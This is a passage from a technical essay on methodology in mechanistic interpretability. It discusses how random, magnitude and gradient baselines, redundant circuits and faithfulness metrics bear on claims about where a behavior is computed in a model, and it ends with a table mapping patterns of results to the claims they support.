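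Research on real models supports this distinction. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing which neurons to train based on a model's weights before fine-tuning is biased and can make learning worse. It proposes estimating the model's state after fine-tuning instead. Chen and colleagues found that restricting training can make circuits change more. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, the circuit distance for attention was 0.84 with all weights trainable, 1.05 with only the circuit trainable and 1.12 with only random components trainable. Perhaps the model builds new mechanisms in whichever components are trainable, although these figures come from single reported runs.

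The clearest evidence is the oracle experiment on TOFU. The researchers knew the mask was correct, but random vectors still did about as well. Such an unlearning test can't refute a causal claim.

This reply implies that fine-tuning results are weak evidence about causal location, whether a method ties with the baselines or beats them. A paper therefore shouldn't cite its training results as support for a causal claim when they are good and call them irrelevant when they are bad.

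### Many adequate masks

Another reply is that a network may have several ways to produce the same behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal units U and V both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only U, with V held at 0, reproduces every output. So do the circuit with only V and the circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between U and V.

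A different test, in which we set one unit directly, can settle this case. If we set U to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only V predicts 0 because it leaves U out. The same intervention on V rules out the circuit containing only U, so only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a large model, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

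Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative circuits and interpretations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that could each compute the function correctly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activations.

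Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by connections that do nothing, so there are likely fewer distinct mechanisms. Networks that learned several logic functions at once also had fewer alternatives, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the problem extended beyond exclusive-or. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

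If a method ties with another informed score, redundancy in the network can reasonably explain the tie, since both masks may contain enough of the network to produce the behavior. The method's result then supports the claim that the parts it selected are sufficient, but not that the behavior is computed only there. If random masks of the same size do just as well, sufficient masks must be common, and finding one is no evidence that the method's score is informative.

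*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction for patching. The effect of patching a component is well defined and measurable, but it doesn't show that the component is *the* location of the mechanism if other routes could produce the same behavior.

### Gradient scores as causal evidence

A gradient score that beats patching may also contain causal information, since SNIP and attribution patching both estimate the effects of interventions. Good performance by either on a deletion test is not a good reason to conclude that the behavior has no causal location, because the score may identify the right parts faster than patching does.

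*Weight Patching* provides some support for this. Across six tasks, a gradient approximation recovered a substantial fraction of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons found by exact interventions on weights. The paper still uses exact interventions for causal validation, which seems right because first-order estimates can fail badly.

If a slower method loses to SNIP or attribution patching, that counts against the method, but much less against the claim about the model. This defense of the claim is weaker when the method loses to gradient magnitude or the Fisher score, which measure the effects of small changes rather than removal, and it hardly applies when the method loses to plain magnitude.

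When two masks disagree, a researcher can intervene on the parts that appear in only one of them. If exact patching confirms that the parts unique to the gradient mask have a causal effect, the original search missed them. If it doesn't, the gradient mask may have scored higher for another reason, such as a better choice of layers for the test.

### When the evaluation prefers a worse circuit

A win over the baseline scores is only as meaningful as the measure used to compare them. Circuits are usually measured by their faithfulness to the full model when the signals outside the circuit are replaced. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one.

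They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, then used 100 new prompts to check how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For a task about comparing years, they instead checked whether the answer was correct. The candidate circuits came from four discovery methods, including attribution patching and exact patching.

On four language-model tasks, with replacement signals taken from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. In those pairs, it did worse by an average of only about 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Since one point is one prompt out of 100, many of these reversals could be sampling noise. Some disagreement is also expected because faithfulness compares probabilities, while the second test compares answers.

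The problem was much worse when the replacement signals were zeros. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidate circuits by editing a known circuit for the year task. Ranking by faithfulness got 4.4% of the pairs wrong when the signals came from other prompts and 53.4% wrong when they were zeros. With zeros, the higher-ranked circuit in those misranked pairs was worse by an average of 25.5 points. This result is a reason for caution about deletion tests, whose outcomes many pruning scores try to predict.

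Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The parts inside the circuit still take input from the rest of the model, and replacing that input changes what they compute. To test this, they searched for original signals that would correct the ranking when restored in 100 misranked pairs, and succeeded in 96. The result supports their explanation, but the search could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair and needed only one to work on both sets of prompts. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it can reverse any ranking.

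The findings of Geng and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for comparisons with baseline scores. A mechanistic mask should beat the baseline on new prompts as well as on faithfulness, and it should keep its lead when the replacement signals change. Meeting this standard would still establish only a causal claim because, as they acknowledge, a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

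### Evidence for an explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes what else an explanation requires. Information that a probe can read from a model may play no part in the behavior, so researchers first need to show that the model uses it. They then need to find out what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and which features of the account stay the same across conditions. At every stage, the choice of unit (a neuron, an attention head or a population of neurons) is a hypothesis that could be wrong.

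Deleting a component can show that it is causally relevant to a behavior without showing its causal role. In zebra finches, for example, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to it causes problems that later disappear. The sudden change disturbs other regions, so its immediate effect doesn't measure what the silenced region normally does.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to identify a part's role by stating what operation it performs and deriving predictions that could distinguish this account from others. The predictions should cover which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave the same.

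In the trained three-weight model, for example, w3 could be adding half of x3 to the output, or it could be working as a switch that adds 1 when x3 is positive and subtracts 1 when x3 is negative. Both accounts fit cases A and B perfectly, where x3 is 2 and −2, so deleting w3 or patching its term between the cases can't distinguish them. But if x3 rises to 4 in case A, the first account predicts an output of 3.2 and the second predicts 2.2. The model outputs 3.2, so the switch account is wrong.

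Working out how parts depend on one another may take several interventions. When researchers silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced the area on both sides, activity didn't recover before the mouse had to act. The two results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and help restore the other, which neither result would show by itself.

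At this stage, an explanation should be compared with other explanations rather than with baseline scores, because a list of large weights doesn't predict what happens when x3 doubles. Beating magnitude isn't enough to support an explanation, nor is losing to magnitude in a training test enough to refute one. Random controls still matter. If an explanation predicts that changing a certain head will flip the model's answer, but changing random heads flips it just as often, the successful prediction is very weak evidence for the explanation.

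Hu and colleagues offer principles and examples from earlier work, without a new experiment or a rule for how much evidence is enough. Few of the localization studies compared here would meet their standard, but many make only usefulness or causal claims, which don't have to meet it.

### What each result supports

Each cell in the table gives the strongest claim of its kind that the pattern of results supports. The table assumes that the comparison was fair, that wins hold across seeds, and that equivalence tests support the ties. "Predicted interventions" are those whose results the researchers' explanation predicted correctly in advance and rival explanations predicted incorrectly.

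| Observed pattern | Usefulness | Causal location | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats random masks only | Targeting these parts is better than choosing at random, but a cheap score does at least as well | Deletion test: the behavior depends on these parts more than on typical ones. Training test: none | None |
| Beats random masks but not layer-matched ones | Choosing these layers helps | Deletion test: the behavior depends on these layers, with no evidence about which parts within them. Training test: none | None |
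| Ties with magnitude | The method works as well as a weight scan | Deletion test, if the mask also beats random ones: the model needs these parts, perhaps for every task. Training test: none | None |
| Beats all baselines on one metric | These are the best parts tested for improving that metric | Deletion test: what the metric measures depends more on these parts than on those the baselines select. Training test: none | None |
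| Loses on training but wins on predicted interventions | None, since another score is a better guide to what to train | The model uses these parts for the behavior now | The proposed computation accounts for the behavior better than the rivals tested |
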